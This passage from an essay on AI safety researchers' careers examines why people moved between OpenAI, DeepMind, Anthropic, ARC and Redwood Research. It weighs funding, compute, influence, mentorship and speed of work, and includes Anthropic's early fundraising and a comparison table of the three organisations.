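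Grant money was also less secure than it looked. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded many safety projects through its charitable fund in 2022, but the fund collapsed with the company that November. Anyone who had left a lab to live on one of those grants could no longer rely on it.

### Anthropic

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 to found Anthropic. They raised $124 million in May 2021, about 19 times what Farquhar thought the whole safety field had spent in 2016. Tallinn led the round and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away, took part, so two of the biggest donors to the outside organisations were also funding a new lab. A second round in 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, raised $580 million.

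By the end of 2021, Anthropic had trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the largest summary-writing model in OpenAI's Reddit experiment. No nonprofit in the field could have afforded to train such models regularly.

When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, it said that he and his colleagues expected their new project to involve less product development and more research. Amodei later told Fortune that the group had been convinced at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more compute, and that making them larger wouldn't be enough without work on alignment. Olah similarly argued that the most valuable safety research needed the largest models.

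Anthropic's founders left a lab when they could raise money, but they used it to start another lab. Their behaviour is good evidence that compute and access to large models mattered to them by 2021. It is weaker evidence about 2016, when Amodei's safety experiments were small and he could choose between two employers with plenty of GPUs. The founders would also own shares in the new company, so their departure doesn't show that they sacrificed income for principle.

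| Organisation | Money | Compute and models | Reasons the founders gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Just over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 | Theory needed little compute; OpenAI and Anthropic later gave access for tests | A return to theory; collaborators leaving OpenAI; influence on policy |
| Redwood Research | About $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 | Openly released models of up to a few billion parameters | Applied research on alignment techniques |
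| Anthropic | $124 million from investors in 2021; $580 million in 2022 | Its own models, with up to 52 billion parameters by the end of 2021 | More research and less product work; safety research on large models |

The people who left OpenAI went where they could do their research. Christiano wanted to work on theory and set up a nonprofit that needed little money. Amodei and Olah needed hundreds of millions of dollars because they wanted to study very large models.

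### Deep learning, influence, mentors and speed

Researchers who expected deep learning to lead to advanced AI had a reason to join a lab regardless of pay. Leike turned to experiments because of this belief. It also explains why a vacancy at MIRI was no use to some people. Demski did not share the belief, which is why he might have gained little from DeepMind's hardware.

But after AlexNet, researchers had good reason to think that neural networks would matter, and salaries rose as companies competed for anyone who could train one. Someone who moved into deep learning in 2016 might have been responding to the evidence, the pay or both, and we can't tell which from the date of the move.

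A change of belief also creates material needs. Once Leike had turned to experiments, compute was a reason to prefer DeepMind to FHI, although it wasn't why he had changed direction. It is hard to know how much compute mattered, because FHI never offered to buy the machines and hire the engineers that might have kept him at Oxford.

Some people wanted to influence the labs from inside. They would be expected to stay in labs even when outside organisations had money, and Leike did, joining OpenAI in the same season that Christiano left it. Christiano cared about influence too, but he thought that labs would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies, and he wanted some of the people applying it not to be "lab partisans". According to MATS's *Paul Christiano*, he has since become a technical adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

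So a wish for influence could lead a researcher toward a lab or away from one. This motive is also connected to compute, because safety researchers wanted to influence OpenAI and DeepMind in particular, and those labs mattered largely because they could afford to build the most capable systems.

Mentorship is a plausible reason for people early in their careers to join a lab, and most of the six were at that stage. When Geoffrey Hinton went from the University of Toronto to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, went with him. The 2021 departures were somewhat similar, in that people who had worked together at OpenAI left together.

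Gofman and Jin found no sign that fewer winners of prestigious AI doctoral fellowships enrolled at universities that had recently lost AI professors. The effect might be larger over a longer period. Berkeley was among the three universities that lost the most AI professors, and a student who wanted to learn from a leading deep-learning researcher was increasingly likely to find that person at a company. If the professors had left for higher pay, pay also helped attract students to companies, even those who never thought about their own salaries.

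Faster work is a better explanation for why people left doctorates than for which employer they chose. Olsson expected that a data science job would also have been faster, and Ziegler could have worked as an engineer at either MIRI or OpenAI. Work was faster at labs than at universities partly because labs had already paid for engineers, shared tools and spare GPUs.
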